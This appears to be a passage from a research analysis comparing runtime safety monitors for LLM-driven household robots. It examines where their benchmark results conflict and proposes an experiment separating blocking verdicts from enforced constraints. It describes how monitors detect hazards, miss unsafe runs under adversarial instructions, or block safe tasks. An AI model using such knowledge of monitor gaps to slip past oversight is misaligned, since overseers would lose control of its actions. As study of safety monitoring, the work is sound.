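The developers of *RoboSafe* (2025) wanted a monitor that could judge an action in context. Turning on a microwave is safe if it contains food and dangerous if it contains a fork. Before each action, a vision-language model lists the visible objects and their properties, retrieves the three most relevant cases from a memory of earlier ones, and writes conditions φ₁ to φₙ as short pieces of Python. RoboSafe blocks the action if

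φ₁ ∨ φ₂ ∨ … ∨ φₙ

is true, meaning that at least one condition detects a danger. Extra conditions can catch more hazards, but a single mistaken one is enough to block a safe action.

A separate check covers the order of actions. At the start of a task, the model derives rules from the instruction, such as turning off the stove within two steps of turning it on. If the agent is about to break such a rule, RoboSafe inserts the missing action and then returns the agent to its original plan. The inserted step is a replacement action because the monitor chooses it, although the paper calls this process replanning.

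The developers tested this on 50 longer tasks from *SafeAgentBench*, in which a robot must complete a step such as closing a tap before moving on. Averaged over three agents, the share of safe plans rose from 10.00% without a monitor to 36.67% with RoboSafe. The share fell to 6.00% with ThinkSafe, which only intercepts actions. A monitor can score better on these tasks by correcting an agent instead of stopping it, but the October benchmark doesn't include them.

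### Two very different results for RoboSafe

RoboSafe's developers claim "near-original task performance". Their results on short tasks support this, but the October benchmark contradicts it. The arrows show the change from no monitor to RoboSafe.

| | Developers' test | October benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe tasks carried out | 84.11% → 4.78% | 47.74% → 5.75% |
| Safe tasks carried out | 96.22% → 89.00% | 64.77% → 11.33% |
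| Agent | Three agents that respond to new observations | One agent that plans everything in advance |
| Monitor's input | Text and images | Text |
| Monitor's language model | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Not stated |

Both tests used GPT-4o as the agent's language model and drew tasks from the same dataset. Yet without a monitor, the agents' success rate on safe tasks was 31 percentage points higher in the developers' test than in Wang and colleagues' test. Different measures of success may explain part of this gap. The developers counted whether the agent could execute its plan, while Wang and colleagues checked whether it achieved the task's goal.

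To intercept 91% of safe tasks in the October benchmark, RoboSafe must have judged individual actions much less accurately than the developers' version did. A weaker agent or a stricter measure of success doesn't explain the result, and neither does the number of checks, since the developers' version also checked every action. If each check errs independently, wrongly flagging 2% of safe actions would interrupt about 10% of five-action tasks. Interrupting 91% would take a rate of about 38%.

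The missing images are one possible cause, although RoboSafe could still consult the simulator's record of the objects. A different language model may have written worse conditions. The developers also started the memory with eight examples based on *SafeAgentBench*, and Wang and colleagues don't report which examples they used. Replacing GPT-4o with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the agent helped only a little. RoboSafe still intercepted 74.92% of safe tasks and lowered completion from 61.87% to 20.74%.

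The type of agent probably affected what happened after an interception. An agent that responds to new observations can try something else, while one that plans every step in advance may have no next step. If the percentages refer to all 300 safe tasks, RoboSafe intercepted 273 and the agent completed 34. The agent therefore completed at least 7 of the intercepted tasks and left at least 239 unfinished.

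RoboSafe's developers report that checking and carrying out an action takes 0.15 seconds, compared with 0.13 seconds without RoboSafe. The extra 0.02 seconds is too short for a call to a large vision-language model, so the 0.15-second figure probably leaves out the time needed to write the conditions.

No experiment has changed these factors one at a time, so the cause of the gap is unknown. Until someone finds it, the developers' 89% is not a reliable prediction of how RoboSafe will perform with another agent.

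### Why RoboGuard's numbers don't add up

According to Wang and colleagues, RoboGuard never intervened in 82.05% of the unsafe runs, yet it cut harm from 47.74% to 23.85%. They attribute this to replanning, which they think can steer the agent away from harm even when RoboGuard doesn't detect a violation at first. But RoboGuard can't trigger replanning in runs where it never intervenes.

Replanning also cannot explain the whole drop in harm, if the benchmark counted interventions as defined. RoboGuard intervened in about 18% of runs. Even if every intervention had prevented harm, the harm rate would have fallen by only 18 percentage points, to about 30%, but it fell by 24 points. With DeepSeek-V3.2, RoboGuard intervened in 7% of runs and the harm rate fell by 18 points. The same mismatch appears with both agents and all five versions of the adversarial instructions, so chance is an unlikely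 explanation.

The benchmark may have counted an intervention only when RoboGuard finally stopped the agent. If so, a plan that RoboGuard rejected once and the agent then revised would not count, and replanning could account for the whole reduction. The paper's discussion of delays gives this some support, because it describes intercepted runs as going through another round of planning before RoboGuard finally stops them. Connecting RoboGuard to the agent may also have changed how the agent planned, making it worse at harmful tasks for reasons unrelated to safety.

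Replanning is therefore plausible but unproven. Wang and colleagues could test it by counting rejected plans separately from stopped runs and by repeating the benchmark with replanning switched off. The algorithm in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* doesn't ask the planner for a new plan, so the benchmark may also have tested a modified version of that algorithm.

RoboGuard did much worse here than in its developers' tests, where it kept unsafe plans below 2.5%. Those tests used a wheeled robot in and around office buildings, and rules suited to that robot may not cover household hazards such as putting a fork in a toaster.

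### What the comparison leaves open

The benchmark can help someone choose among these six monitors for a similar agent, but it can't show whether constraints work better than verdicts. RoboSafe and Llama Guard differ in what they return, and also in their rules, their language models and when they check. None of the six gives the agent a set of permitted actions and lets it choose among them.

The tasks also leave little room for constraints to help. Harm is the goal of the unsafe instructions, so the monitor's best response is to stop the agent. It has no reason to intervene in the safe tasks, which contain no intended hazard. Neither set includes an acceptable task with an avoidable danger, such as heating food in a microwave that still has a fork in it. Each run ends when the agent stops, so the results don't show any harm that might follow.

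### An experiment that isolates the output

A fair test would use one hazard detector and change only what happens after it finds a danger. In *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems*, Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026) describe a system that could serve as a starting point because it produces both verdicts and constraints from the same hazard analysis. A language model lists a command's hazards, and the system matches each one to a template of conditions that would prevent it. The system rejects the command if a severe hazard can't be prevented, and asks a person if important information is missing. Otherwise, it turns the templates into a contract that specifies what must always be true, what must be true before particular actions, and when the robot must stop.

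In the microwave example, the experiment could compare four responses when the agent tries to switch the microwave on.

| Response | What happens next |
|---|---|
| Verdict that ends the run | The agent stops |
| Verdict with retries | The agent learns only that the monitor blocked the action, and proposes another |
| Feedback | The agent learns that there is a fork inside, and proposes another action |
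| Enforced constraint | The agent receives the rule "keep the microwave off until the fork is out", and software enforces it |

The agent, detector and time limit would be the same throughout, as would the number of retries for every response except the first. AgentSpec's format suits this design because a researcher can change a rule's response without changing its trigger or condition.

The detector should read hazards directly from the simulator so that its output is always the same for the same situation. Researchers could then add missed hazards and false alarms at chosen rates. With a monitor that stops the task when it detects a hazard, a false alarm would end the whole task, but with one that emits a constraint, it might rule out only one of several ways to finish.

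The tasks should include harmful requests, harmless chores, chores with an avoidable hazard, and situations that get worse if the agent stops, such as a pan left on a hot stove. The simulation should keep running after the agent stops, so that a fire that starts five minutes later still counts as harm. Constraints will probably let the agent finish chores with an avoidable hazard that a block verdict would stop, and they might also prevent harm in the hot stove case.

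To detect small differences, the experiment would need more tasks than the October benchmark has. If about 60% of tasks succeed, separate groups of 300 tasks give an 80% chance of detecting an 11-percentage-point difference. Detecting a 5-point difference would take about 1,500 tasks per group, though running the same tasks under every response could reduce that number.
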